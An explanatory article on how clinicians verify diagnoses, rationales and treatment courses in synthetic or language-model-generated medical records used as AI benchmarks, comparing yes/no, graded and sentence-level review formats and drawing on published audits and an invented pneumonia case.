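# How clinicians check medical records written or simulated by language models: questions, reviewers and audit standards

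## What clinicians are asked to verify, and why

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of test problems for artificial intelligence systems that do clinical work. Each problem, or case, consists of a patient record, a task such as naming the diagnosis, and a reference answer. Developers run a language model (a program that generates text, such as GPT-4o) on the cases, compare its output with the reference answers and publish a score. If a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

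Many recent benchmarks use synthetic records, which a language model, a rule-based simulator or both generated. The reference answers often came from the same source. Because the patients aren't real, no biopsy or follow-up visit can settle what was wrong with them. Researchers therefore usually rely on a clinician audit, in which clinicians read some or all of the cases and record a verdict on each. What the clinicians need to check depends on how the researchers produced the cases, which in turn depends on why they didn't use real charts.

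### Why authors do without real charts

Researchers usually turn to synthetic records because of privacy. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) lists the obstacles to releasing a hospital's data as an open benchmark: privacy regulation, ethics review, data use agreements, de-identification requirements and each institution's own rules. Even the de-identified collections that researchers can get are restricted. *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the terms of MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of hospital records, do not allow uploads to closed commercial models, which are often the ones people most want to test.

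Real charts also contain few cases of rare diseases, since a hospital can only record the patients it has seen. *Patient-Zero* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built 60,000 records covering 98 diseases from medical reference knowledge alone, partly because a generator that starts from real records inherits their narrow mix. But generated records can also consist mostly of common diseases. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026), three common infections (viral sinusitis, viral pharyngitis and acute bronchitis) made up 67.8% of the 1,034 diagnostic cases taken from a simulator that follows population frequencies.

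Cost also limits how much clinicians are asked to verify. Rabaey, Heytens and Demeester (2024), in *SimSUM*, generated 10,000 notes on invented primary care visits, each in a full and an abbreviated version, for about $150, or 1.5 cents per patient. *ClinDEF* (2025), a benchmark of simulated consultations, paid five clinicians $750 in total to check 200 cases, or $3.75 per case. At these rates, checking a case costs about 250 times as much as writing one, which helps explain why most audits cover only a sample.

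The last reason is control over the right answer. When a real chart has missing notes or inconsistent coding, Park and colleagues argue, nobody can tell whether a model reasoned badly or the record was incomplete. Real charts also cause problems when the test is a conversation. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automatic Evaluation for LLMs' Clinical Capabilities*, give the example of a model that recommends a brain scan the real patient never had. There is no result to report, so the consultation breaks off. An invented patient can have a result for every test, and whoever writes the case can choose the disease first, so the intended answer is known from the start. A clinician's main task is to check whether the finished record still supports that answer.

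### Where errors get in

The oldest method is the rule-based simulator, a program that moves imaginary people through illness and care according to rules and probabilities set by its developers. The best known is Synthea, which is open source and, according to *Synthetic data in health care*, draws on census and health statistics and clinical guidelines. *The validity of synthetic clinical data* explains that each disease module in Synthea takes the patient through the steps that guidelines recommend and sets the outcome from published findings or expert opinion, and that it imitates real care only if its developers have set it up correctly. A mistake in a module affects every patient who passes through the faulty step, so a clinician might do better to check the module than to read ten records with the same fault. According to *Sharing Biomedical Data*, Synthea also has limited capacity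 to model varied outcomes, so each record can be sound while the set as a whole is too uniform.

Models can score much higher or much lower on simulated records than on real ones. *EHRStruct* (2025) tested models on the same tasks using simulated records from Synthea and real intensive care records from eICU. Gemini-2.5 scored 83 on one task with the simulated records and 36 with the real ones, while on another task it scored 58 and 84, respectively.

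Abbasian and colleagues used Synthea's own diagnosis as the reference answer. They hid about half of each patient's symptoms and had a questioning program recover them from a simulated user, who answered from the complete case. Even then, the five models they tested named the exact diagnosis in only 57.7% to 71.1% of cases, although the right one was among their top five about nine times in ten. Some of the misses are surely model errors, but others may be cases in which the full symptom list fits two of the 32 possible diagnoses equally well. A clinician who is asked whether the symptoms fit the recorded diagnosis better than similar ones can separate these two kinds of miss, which the score cannot do.

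A second method fixes the facts first, then has a language model write the note around them. Rabaey and colleagues began with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. A medical expert set those probabilities from personal experience and the population of a local practice in Belgium; for instance, the chance that asthma alone causes shortness of breath is 0.9. The network generates a random patient by drawing underlying conditions first, then pneumonia, a common cold or neither, and then symptoms. GPT-4o writes the note from the symptoms and underlying conditions, without the diagnosis, because a doctor taking notes during a visit would not have it yet. The diagnosis is reflected only in the adjectives, so a cough from asthma may be described as "attack-related" and one from pneumonia as lasting over a week.

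Errors can enter at three points. The expert's probabilities may be off. The random draw may produce a patient whose symptoms do not suggest the disease that the network assigned. And the model invents details, which the authors allowed for the physical examination but not for symptoms. When doctors later compared the notes with the instructions, most of the discrepancies were violations of rules like the one against inventing symptoms, usually an added symptom. Because the model isn't given the diagnosis, it can also write examination findings that count against that diagnosis, such as clear lungs in a patient with pneumonia. The clinician therefore has to check whether the note still leads to the diagnosis.

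Automatic checks catch some errors. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) uses another model to compare each note with a preset patient journey. The check prioritizes whether the note includes every detail of the journey, and it accepts extra details that are consistent with the journey. A wrong drug dose can therefore pass if the journey mentions no dose, so clinician review is most useful for the added details.

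Sometimes the model writes the record and the answer together. Rao and colleagues describe CALLM, which generates diagnostic interviews for post-traumatic stress disorder. The model writes both the patient's reply and the clinical reasoning behind it, so there is no outside fact to check either part against. If the model's representation of the disorder is wrong, the same mistake will probably appear in both parts, and they will agree. A reviewer who checks only whether the answer fits the record will then pass the case. It is safer for the reviewer to work out the diagnosis independently.

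*Patient-Zero* falls between these methods. It starts from a named disease, has a model write a standard outline of it, and then generates the patient's profile, symptoms and test results in turn. Fixed rules check ages, dates, arithmetic and physiological ranges, a model checks relations that are hard to express as rules, and the system regenerates any section that fails. However, an error in the outline would carry through to everything generated from it.

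Some benchmarks start with a real chart and have a model produce the answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical risk scores. GPT-3.5 matched each patient's story to a score, GPT-4 extracted the values needed, and scripts calculated the result. GPT-3.5 can pick a score that does not suit the patient, GPT-4 can misread or invent a value, and the script can depart from the published formula. The audit by Ye and colleagues found that such errors were common. In *ClinicalMC* (2026), GPT-4o writes an initial treatment plan from a real patient's main complaint, examination results and diagnosis. Clinicians reviewing these benchmarks need to recompute the score or judge the plan against the chart. They don't need to check whether the patient seems plausible,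 because the patient is real.

In benchmarks with simulated patients, one model plays the patient and answers from a hidden record while the tested model asks questions. The simulated patient may contradict the record, reveal the diagnosis, or add details that the record doesn't contain. Lai and colleagues compare every reply with the stored facts and reject contradictions, but they allow new details that contradict nothing and add them to the patient's memory. Because these details depend on the questions, two tested models can end up with somewhat different patients under the same case number. The audit therefore has to cover transcripts as well as records. The clinicians who reviewed *ClinDEF* checked whether the simulated patient or examiner had disclosed the diagnosis too early, and whether their statements fitted the disease.

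### Diagnosis, rationale and treatment course

Whatever the method, clinicians mostly judge a case's diagnosis, rationale and treatment course. The diagnosis is the disease, or list of diseases, that the record or reference answer attributes to the patient. The rationale explains which findings support the diagnosis, why the doctor ordered certain tests, and why other diseases are less likely. It may appear in the record as the doctor's assessment, or beside the reference answer as an explanation. The treatment course covers what the patient received and in what order, how the patient responded, and any change of plan. In *ClinicalMC*, two clinicians sampled 30% of the cases and considered the sequence of examinations, the diagnostic reasoning and the treatment decisions, along with any medical inaccuracy or safety risk.

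One part of a record can be wrong even when another is right. Liu and colleagues, who score diagnosis and treatment separately, print a simplified sample record of a patient with frequent urination. The diagnosis is prostate cancer, but the treatment is "TURBT" (transurethral resection of a bladder tumour), an operation for bladder cancer. This may just be a slip in an illustration. Still, clinicians helped design these records, and a reviewer who checked only whether the diagnosis suited the symptoms would have missed the error.

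### Realistic, correct, and right to score against

A clinician who approves a case may be vouching for its realism, its clinical correctness, or the validity of its reference answer. A record is realistic if it looks like one from real care, and clinically correct if what it states is right by medical knowledge. The reference answer is valid if, given the information the tested model sees, it should be marked correct and no other answer deserves equal credit.

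Coherence, clinical accuracy and resemblance to real notes do not guarantee one another. In *Almost Clinical*, Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026) found that model-written mental health records were coherent and used suitable terminology but contained errors in medication use and diagnostic procedures. Five general practitioners rated 30 *SimSUM* notes an average of 4.92 out of 5 for clinical accuracy, but several said the clean language and full sentences did not look like their own notes.

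That 4.92 also has a limit which is easy to overlook. The doctors saw the notes and the instructions behind them, and the authors had kept the diagnosis out of both. Their ratings therefore cannot show that the diagnosis was right. For the benchmark's main purpose, finding symptoms in text, this hardly matters: the reference answer there is the list of symptoms, and the doctors did compare the notes with it. Anyone who reused the same records to test diagnosis would have no clinician's verdict to rely on. (Park and colleagues avoided this kind of confusion by testing the realism of their records and the soundness of their answers in separate studies.)

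Faithfulness to source means only that a statement agrees with the material behind it, but it is easy to mistake for correctness. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) keeps the two strictly separate. Its checking model compares each claim with a summary by the treating clinician and is instructed not to use outside clinical knowledge, so a claim that repeated an error in that summary would pass as "supported". *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) uses "clinical correctness" for a score that is much closer to faithfulness, because its graders, also models, compare a patient's account with an excerpt from the chart.

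It also matters who did each check. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a senior physician reviewed a quarter of the sessions for clinical plausibility, and 95% of those passed. Eight annotators with research experience in clinical AI and language processing checked whether every field was correct. Both checks are useful, but "physician-reviewed" describes only the plausibility check.

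How often anyone performs such checks is hard to say because the figures in one scoping review conflict. *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation for Biomedical Research and Applications* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers 59 studies. In its first version, the abstract gives the share with human assessment as 55.9%, but the main text gives 44.06% and describes that as a minority. The journal version repeats the lower figure. The study-by-study table in each version supports the higher figure, with 33 studies that had human involvement and 26 that did not. Since 26 out of 59 is 44.1%, the text probably gives the share of studies that had none.

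Even the 55.9% is a generous count of clinician review, because it includes human involvement in generating the data or evaluating the task, and those humans could be biomedical researchers rather than clinicians. Most of the 59 studies also made their data to train models, where a wrong record is one bad example among thousands, whereas a wrong record in a benchmark causes every model that answers correctly to be marked wrong.

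## Which questions to ask about diagnosis, rationale and treatment

Clinicians can understand the question "Is this record correct?" in several ways. In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman comes to a British hospital after four days of fever and a cough with rusty sputum. The doctor hears crackles over the lower right lung, and an X-ray shows consolidation there (fluid filling the air spaces). The recorded diagnosis, pneumonia, is correct. The rationale cites the fever, the cough, the X-ray and a blood culture that grew *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia, but the record contains no blood culture. The doctor prescribes amoxicillin, a penicillin, and the fever settles by the third day, but the allergy section lists a life-threatening reaction to penicillin (anaphylaxis) in 2015.

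If a record gives the right diagnosis but a treatment that could have killed the patient, one clinician might call it correct and another incorrect. The audit would count them as disagreeing even though they agree on every fact in the case. Researchers can avoid this by replacing the overall question of whether the record is correct with yes-or-no questions, each about a single fact.

### The Safer Dx Instrument

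In *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors*, Al-Mutairi, Meyer and colleagues (2016) report that physicians in their earlier work reached only fair agreement on whether a real chart contained a diagnostic error, despite extensive training. They therefore wrote a questionnaire of 12 statements for reviewers to rate from 1 (strongly agree) to 6 (strongly disagree). Eleven concern steps in the diagnosis, and the last is an overall verdict. The first three cover, separately, whether the history, the physical examination and the test results suggested another diagnosis that the doctor failed to consider. Others cover ignored warning signs, misread tests, and whether the doctor's first list of possible diagnoses included the final one.

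One physician tried the questionnaire on 389 primary care charts without knowing what earlier reviewers had decided. The physician found 71% of the 129 errors they had identified and cleared 90% of the other charts. Both figures measure agreement with other physicians' opinions, so some of the "missed" errors may not have been errors. Even with detailed questions, a second physician who reviewed 30 of the charts disagreed with the first on 5 of them.

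The results do give some support to narrow questions. The statement that the initial assessment was appropriate, which is a broad judgment, had a correlation of 0.81 with the overall verdict. The statement that the first list of diagnoses included the final one had a correlation of 0.80, and a reviewer can settle that by reading the list. (The same person gave all the ratings, so the overall impression may have influenced the individual answers.)

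Singh, Khanna and colleagues (2019), in *Recommendations for using the Revised Safer Dx Instrument*, extended the questionnaire from primary care to all health care settings. According to *Revised Safer Diagnosis (Safer Dx) Instrument* (2022), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the revision added a neutral point to the scale, removed negative wording and added a question about missed follow-up of test results. Nobody had published a validation of the revised version by 2022. It has 13 items. According to *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, the first 12 have no scores of their own and only prepare the reviewer to give a verdict in the last.

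An audit of synthetic records can use these questions about diagnosis, but it also needs others. Safer Dx reviewers judge a doctor's decision partly by what happened next, and in the 2016 study they could read up to a year of later notes. For an invented patient, the generator wrote any later course too. The questionnaire also relies on the chart to report real findings, and none of its original 12 statements concerns treatment, so a reviewer could apply it properly to the invented case and find nothing wrong.

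### Diagnosis

Reviewers need to answer whether the recorded findings support the diagnosis and whether another diagnosis fits equally well, naming it if one does. The second question is necessary because the same findings can support two diseases. If another diagnosis fits equally well, the recorded one may be medically sound, but it is not a valid reference answer.

The reviewer should then check whether someone could reach the diagnosis from what the tested model will see, which is often less than the full record. *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 2,428 real visits to general practitioners. The tested model has up to ten turns to question a simulated patient and request examinations and tests. Two senior physicians checked, among other things, whether the evidence was sufficient for a general practitioner to confirm the diagnosis. In one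 sample case, a 28-year-old man with headaches has had a brain MRI, but a model that orders the scan would receive only the entry "Brain MRI performed," without the result. This case also includes a normal CT result, which makes up for the omission, but in another case the diagnosis might depend on the missing result.

A text can also have the opposite fault and give the answer away. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues removed diagnostic statements and treatment recommendations from the notes. But the models they tested also receive a list of the examinations and tests available for each patient, which comes from the original record. If that list includes troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) and an electrocardiogram, the model has a hint before it asks anything. A reviewer who reads only the patient's notes would miss this, so reviewers should be asked whether anything the model receives,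 including the instructions, gives the answer away.

### Rationale

A rationale can fail because it cites a finding that isn't in the record, because the conclusion doesn't follow from the findings, or because it ignores evidence against the diagnosis. Reviewers can find the first fault by comparing the rationale with the record, but they need medical judgment to find the other two.

*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) checks separately whether a claim matches the medical record and whether it is clinically sound. It tests language models that explain discharge instructions to simulated patients, using notes from 320 real hospital stays. Part of the evaluation splits the explanations into single claims, such as the dose of a drug or a symptom to watch for. Another language model then gives each claim two labels. The first is whether the discharge note supports the claim, contradicts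 it or doesn't address it. The second is whether the claim is appropriate, questionable or harmful for the patient on clinical merit alone.

The two labels can differ in either direction. Telling a patient to call about a high fever after surgery is good advice even if the note never mentions fever, and a dangerous instruction is still harmful if it was copied accurately from the note.

In the invented case, each check finds only one of the two faults. A positive blood culture would be strong evidence for this pneumonia, so a reviewer who considers only clinical merit will accept the rationale and miss the error that comparison with the record would reveal. The prescription and the drug chart both show that she received amoxicillin, so a reviewer needs clinical judgment to recognize that it was dangerous.

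Before auditors apply the DischargeBench labels to a rationale, they need to change how the labels treat claims that the note doesn't address. Jang and colleagues accept such claims because an educator may properly add general advice. A rationale can likewise include general knowledge, for example that bacterial pneumonia often causes consolidation. But if it cites a result for this patient that isn't in the record, that is a fault. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the record contains each patient finding the rationale cites, rather than whether it supports every sentence.

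Judging clinical merit also seems to be harder than comparing a claim with the note. Three physicians labelled 80 of the claims under the same instructions as the judge. Their agreement was 0.67 for comparison with the note and 0.59 for clinical merit, measured by Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when reviewers always agree. The kappa for clinical merit includes partial credit for near misses, which usually raises it, so the real difference may be larger. The 80 claims were chosen to include many that the judge considered harmful, and agreement on ordinary claims could be different.

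### Treatment course

A treatment can be indicated (appropriate for the diagnosis) and still be contraindicated (unsafe for the particular patient). For example, amoxicillin is a common antibiotic for pneumonia, but it is unsafe for a patient who is allergic to it. A reviewer asked only whether the treatment suits the diagnosis could reasonably say yes without looking at the allergy section.

Reviewers also need to ask about the order of events, the dose and the patient's response to treatment. The order is wrong if the patient receives an antibiotic before anyone has examined her, and the response is implausible if her fever disappears minutes after the first tablet. If the patient is invented, reviewers can judge only whether the response is plausible.

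The right drug or dose can also depend on the country and the year. Chen and colleagues asked two physicians to judge whether each treatment plan was "safe and aligned with primary care guidelines", but didn't name a guideline. The physicians were certified "in their respective countries of practice", so they may have had different guidelines in mind. In DischargeBench, physicians practising in South Korea used their own expertise to judge advice based on American hospital notes. The difference in country matters little for advice such as calling about a fever, but more for a dose of amoxicillin, because national recommendations for pneumonia differ.

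The form should name one guideline and its edition, and the record should state where and when the case takes place. The tested model also needs this information, because without it a model that follows another country's current guideline has made no mistake, and the reference answer is too narrow.

### A published set of yes/no questions

Chen and colleagues also audited their simulated patients and published the exact questions. The patient records are real, but GPT-4o-mini plays the patient. They took 32 complete dialogues, two from each of the 16 tested models. Each pair included one patient with an ordinary manner and one who was forgetful, confused or both. Two senior physicians read each dialogue alongside the original record and the description of the patient's manner, then independently answered three questions.

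| Question | Answered for | Yes | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is all clinical information in this turn consistent with the record? | each patient turn | 96.9% | 0.98 |
| Could a real patient plausibly have said this? | each patient turn | 93.8% | 0.92 |
| Does the patient's behaviour fit the assigned manner? | whole dialogue | 87.5% | 0.81 |

The questions separate consistency with the record from realism, and each applies to a definite piece of text. But the physicians had to answer yes to the consistency question for every turn without clinical information, such as a greeting. These turns cannot fail, so counting them towards the 96.9% makes the result look better. If they were half of all turns, the 3.1% that failed would be 6.2% of the turns that could have failed. The paper doesn't give the actual share. A third answer, "no clinical content", would have made it possible to exclude these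 turns from the percentage.

The kappa of 0.81 for the last question is also hard to explain. If 28 of 32 dialogues passed, one disagreement between the physicians would give a kappa of at least 0.84, and two would give at most 0.77, so no number of disagreements gives 0.81. The figure may come from a calculation that the paper doesn't describe.

### Drafting the questions

Each question should cover one fact, because a no to a combined question doesn't show what is wrong. A reviewer asked whether a treatment is "safe and aligned with primary care guidelines" would answer no both for a dangerous drug and for a harmless departure from the guidelines. Similarly, in the hospital version of Safer Dx used by Dalal and colleagues (2024, *Final Chart Review Tool*), a reviewer who agrees with one item could mean either that the doctor wrote no list of possible diagnoses or that the list left out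 the final diagnosis.

Omissions need their own questions because a reviewer reading line by line judges only what is there. A model that never mentions warning signs makes no false claims about them, so Jang and colleagues added a checklist of 21 questions about whether the conversation covered particular topics. Comparison with the source won't reliably find omissions either, since the source may have the same gap. According to an estimate in the DischargeBench judging instructions, the discharge notes leave out about 69% of the warning signs that standard care requires. In an audit of synthetic records, reviewers might ask whether the rationale leaves out contrary evidence and whether the plan leaves out necessary treatment.

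Reviewers also need a way to mark a question as not applicable without it counting as a no, as it did on the DischargeBench checklist. DischargeBench later excluded questions on topics absent from a patient's discharge information, but it kept the question about procedures during the hospital stay for any patient who had received treatment. A model could therefore lose points for not discussing an operation with a patient who had only had antibiotics. Jang and colleagues identify this as the main reason surgical cases scored higher on the checklist than medical ones.

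A neutral point on a rating scale doesn't show why a reviewer is unsure. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, a 2026 study, used the revised Safer Dx questionnaire and treated a final rating of 3 or 4 out of 7 as "unsure". Senior internists helped to settle those cases. But a reviewer may be unsure because the evidence is balanced, because the record lacks a test result, or because the case belongs to another specialty. Authors can complete the record in the second case and find another reviewer in the third, but only if the form offers "cannot judge from this record" and "outside my field" as separate answers. DischargeBench includes pregnancy and congenital conditions, but the three physicians who labelled its claims were an emergency physician, an oncologist and a psychiatrist, and none of the labels allowed them to decline to judge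 a claim.

Reviewers who answer no should give a written reason. Chen and colleagues required an explanation only when a physician discarded a whole case. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) required physicians to choose at least one reason from a preset list for every rating they gave to language models' answers to health questions. Preset reasons are easy to count, but they only cover faults that the authors expected. Free text can show that the question itself is unclear. In DischargeBench, the majority of physicians confirmed as harmful only 17 of the 35 claims that the judge had labelled harmful. Their comments show that they had often noticed the same flaw but considered it suboptimal rather than dangerous. A clearer definition of harm on the form might have prevented some of this disagreement.

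If reviewers have to write something only when they answer no, though, a tired reviewer has a reason to answer yes. Requiring a quotation from the record for each yes makes the effort more equal and forces the reviewer to look at the record. The DischargeBench judge has to copy the passage that supports or contradicts each claim. A reviewer who tried to do this for the blood culture would find no passage to copy.

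Finally, answering yes to some of the questions should indicate a fault in the case. Otherwise a reviewer can pass a case by answering yes to every question. In the original Safer Dx questionnaire, agreeing with most statements suggested an error, while agreeing with the other three suggested there was none. Questions where yes indicates a fault can still avoid negative wording, which the revised questionnaire removed. "Is any treatment contraindicated?" is clear, whereas "The treatment was not inappropriate" is easy to misread.

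### The invented case, filled in

The form below applies these rules to the pneumonia case. The tested model receives the history, examination and test results. The form names the British guideline in force on the date of admission. Text in quotation marks comes from the invented record.

| Question | Fault if | Answer | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the findings support the diagnosis? | no | Yes | "Consolidation, right lower lobe"; "38.9 °C" |
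| Does another diagnosis fit equally well? | yes | No | A clot in the lung would rarely cause so high a fever |
| Can a clinician reach the diagnosis from what the model sees? | no | Yes | "Crackles at right base", with the X-ray report |
| Does that text give the diagnosis away? | yes | No | It names neither pneumonia nor an antibiotic |
| Is every finding cited in the rationale in the record? | no | **No** | No order or result for a blood culture |
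| Does the diagnosis follow from the cited findings that are in the record? | no | Yes | "Consolidation, right lower lobe", with fever and cough |
| Does the rationale ignore contrary evidence? | yes | No | None in the history, examination or tests |
| Does the diagnosis call for an antibiotic? | no | Yes | "Community-acquired pneumonia" |
| Is any treatment contraindicated? | yes | **Yes** | "Penicillin: anaphylaxis, 2015"; "amoxicillin" |
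| Apart from the antibiotic, is a necessary treatment missing? | yes | No | Oxygen saturation is 95% without extra oxygen |
| Is the order of events plausible? | no | Yes | "X-ray 10:40"; "first dose 11:30" |
| Is the dose within the guideline's range? | no | Yes | "500 mg three times a day" |
| Does the guideline recommend this regimen at this severity? | no | Cannot judge | With 30 breaths a minute, the severity score depends on blood urea, which nobody measured |
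| Is the response plausible? | no | Yes | "Day 3: 37.2 °C" |

Eleven answers are favourable, two identify faults and one identifies a gap. From these answers, the authors can delete the blood culture from the rationale, replace the amoxicillin with a drug that is safe for this patient, and add a urea result. If the form had asked only "Is this record correct?", they would have had to discard or rewrite the case after a no without knowing why, and would have kept both faults after a yes.

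How much the faults matter depends on what the benchmark scores. If the model only has to name the diagnosis, neither fault affects its score and the case is usable as it stands. If the benchmark scores reasoning against the written rationale, a model could lose credit for not citing a blood culture it was never shown. If it scores treatment, the reference answer is amoxicillin, so a model that avoids penicillin because of the allergy is marked wrong.

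For the same reason, it would be a mistake to turn the answers into a percentage. Eleven out of 14 is 79%, which would look acceptable even though the doctor in the record gives a patient a drug that could kill her. It is better to decide in advance which answers disqualify a case for each task. Chen and colleagues kept a patient record only if both physicians passed it on every criterion and also chose to retain it overall.

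The overall decision is worth keeping at the end of the form because no list of questions covers every possible fault. If a reviewer finds nothing wrong on any question but still rejects the case, the written reason will probably show which question is missing from the form.

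## Yes/no answers, graded scales and sentence-by-sentence review

The form for the pneumonia case offers "yes", "no" and "cannot judge", and each answer covers the whole record. Other audits ask clinicians for a score from 1 to 5, or for a separate verdict on every sentence. The choice of format can change the result even when the reviewers and the text stay the same. In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated answers to patients' questions. Doctors' answers averaged 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when the physicians rated each answer as a whole, and 0.99 when they rated each sentence separately.

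### Yes or no

Yes/no answers are quick to give and easy to count. In the *ClinDEF* audit of 200 simulated consultations, the clinicians found by majority vote that 99.0% did not disclose the diagnosis early and 93.5% were clinically coherent and realistic. The format suits the question about disclosure, because the simulated patient either has named the disease or hasn't. But coherence comes in degrees, which a yes/no answer doesn't record, so the 13 consultations that failed the question about coherence and realism could include both an impossible course of illness and a merely unusual one.

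Each reviewer therefore has to decide how bad a fault must be before the answer becomes no, and forms seldom specify this. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 clinicians compared 30 summaries with the discharge letters they were based on. One letter listed vitamin D on admission but not among the discharge drugs, and the summary called it "unchanged". Some reviewers counted this as invented information and others didn't, because they differed over how much a summary may infer. On a typical question about medication, 69% of the clinicians gave the same answer, compared with 84% for questions about content in general.

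Reviewers can disagree about which cases to flag, which is harder to allow for than a difference in strictness. In *MamaReason* (2026), two clinicians reviewed a language model's reasoning in 35 cases. On one yes/no question, the first flagged 15 cases and the second 12, but they had only seven in common. If the second had simply been more lenient, all 12 would have been among the first's 15, so the two probably understood the question differently or noticed different faults.

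Writing the threshold on the form helps. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, asked doctors whether the consultation transcript supported each sentence of a model-written note. The doctors classed an unsupported sentence as a major error if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and as a minor error otherwise. Of 191 unsupported sentences, 84 were major errors. Reviewers who find a fault in a benchmark audit could be asked whether it would change the reference answer.

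### A third answer

DischargeBench used three labels to separate claims that the source contradicts from claims that it doesn't address. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) did the same with "supported", "not supported" and "not addressed". A yes/no form would record the same answer for both kinds of claim. For example, one model-written summary in the paper attributes a patient's intubation (the insertion of a breathing tube) to worsening septic shock, but according to the chart, the patient was intubated for a procedure. The summary also mentions vomiting, which isn't in the chart.

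The extra label also gives reviewers another boundary to disagree about. In the same example, the model acting as judge labelled a history of heart muscle disease "not supported" and the vomiting "not addressed", both because the chart didn't mention them. Clinicians also disagreed. Three of them labelled each of 13,290 statements, and on model-written text they agreed 85% to 89% of the time. Where at least one had chosen "not supported", agreement was only 31% to 34%. Some of that drop is expected, because selecting statements with at least one vote for a rare label will include many where only one reviewer chose it. Even so, the three clinicians were unanimous on at most about a third of these statements, which are where accurate labels matter most in an audit.

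None of the three labels shows how serious an error is. A wrong reason for a breathing tube and a tenfold overdose would both be labeled "not supported".

### Scores from 1 to 5

A graded scale can record severity, at least in principle. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, used one to check synthetic records of patients with liver cancer. A language model had expanded entries from an American cancer registry into full records, which the researchers used to train another model rather than to test one. Three senior liver specialists, each with at least ten years of experience, scored 140 of these records from 1 (highly unreasonable) to 5 (fully reasonable) on six dimensions:

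- whether the patient's performance status (a grade for how well someone manages daily life) was plausible
- whether the grade for liver function fitted the test results
- whether the recorded spread of the cancer matched the imaging
- whether the laboratory results were consistent with one another and with liver cancer
- whether the imaging report was realistic
- whether the whole record made sense as one patient's story

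The specialists had to give a written reason for any score of 3 or less. The mean score was 4.81, and 96.0% of the 2,518 ratings were 4 or 5.

When most scores are this close to the maximum, the mean can hide a few bad records. The specialists gave 31 ratings of 1 or 2. The published totals don't show whether these were all given to three records or spread over 31, and the mean would be 4.81 either way. Averaging over the six dimensions also hides low scores on a single dimension. Fourteen records had a mean below 4 on performance status, but only three had a mean below 4 over all six dimensions, because high scores for laboratory results could offset a low score for an implausible performance status. Doctors use performance status to choose a treatment for liver cancer, so an implausible value could make a benchmark's reference answer wrong.

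The rule about written reasons may also have raised scores. A 4 counted as clinically acceptable and needed no explanation, so a specialist with a slight doubt could avoid writing one by giving a 4 instead of a 3. The scores don't show how often this happened.

Scores that cluster at the top of a scale can also hide a difference between two sets of texts. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries, one by a doctor and one by GPT-4o. Two clinicians scored each pair without knowing which was which. Both kinds of summary had a median of 5 out of 5 for correctness and a median total of 14 out of 15. The totals matched partly because the model's summaries lost points for completeness and gained them for conciseness. Twenty of the model's summaries scored 2 or less for completeness, and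 half of those left out the clinical course.

The same clinicians also answered a yes/no question about whether they would trust the summary in routine care. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries but only 85.3% of the model's. The scales had missed this difference, but the yes/no answers don't show what lay behind it. Mehri and colleagues suspect that some reviewers trusted the model's summaries less because they recognised its style, so the result doesn't prove that yes/no questions are more sensitive to errors.

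An overall grade can be favourable despite many specific faults. Deschepper's clinicians answered 33 yes/no questions about the content of each summary and reported a fault in about 22% of their answers, yet they rated nearly 70% of the summaries good or very good. Both results can be right, because a summary with a few small omissions may still be useful. But the overall grades don't show that the medication section was the weakest, with 68% of answers favourable.

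On a graded scale, a 4 can mean "correct but badly written" to one reviewer and "one small error" to another. The two clinicians in *MamaReason* also scored each case from 1 to 5 for clinical acceptability. They chose the same score in 15 of the 35 cases and were within one point of each other in 29. Reviewers who differ by one point can still disagree about whether a case is acceptable. In the liver cancer study, for example, a 4 counted as acceptable but a 3 did not.

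### Whole texts and single sentences

Bologna and colleagues tested how the amount of text under review affects the ratings. They took 100 questions that real patients had put to a health app and collected one answer to each from a doctor, one from the language model GPT-4 and one from the language model Llama 3.1, for a total of 300 question-and-answer pairs. The six physicians worked in two groups of three, and each group rated 150 pairs. They rated whole answers in some blocks and individual sentences in others, then later rated the same answers in the other format. For the sentence ratings, they saw the full answer with one sentence highlighted, and rated up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer. In both formats, they used a five-point scale to rate how far they agreed that the text was correct, was relevant to the question and told the patient about risks.

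| Agreement between physicians | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

The figures are Randolph's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. The last column has two values because the researchers analysed the sentence ratings both individually and after combining them into one verdict per answer.

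The opposite results for correctness and relevance make sense. One patient asked what causes ringworm, and the doctor's answer ended by saying that treatment usually consists of antifungal drugs applied to the skin. A physician can judge from that sentence alone whether it is correct, but its relevance depends on what else the patient might want to know, which physicians can reasonably disagree about. Risks are even harder to judge, because reviewers have to notice what an answer leaves out.

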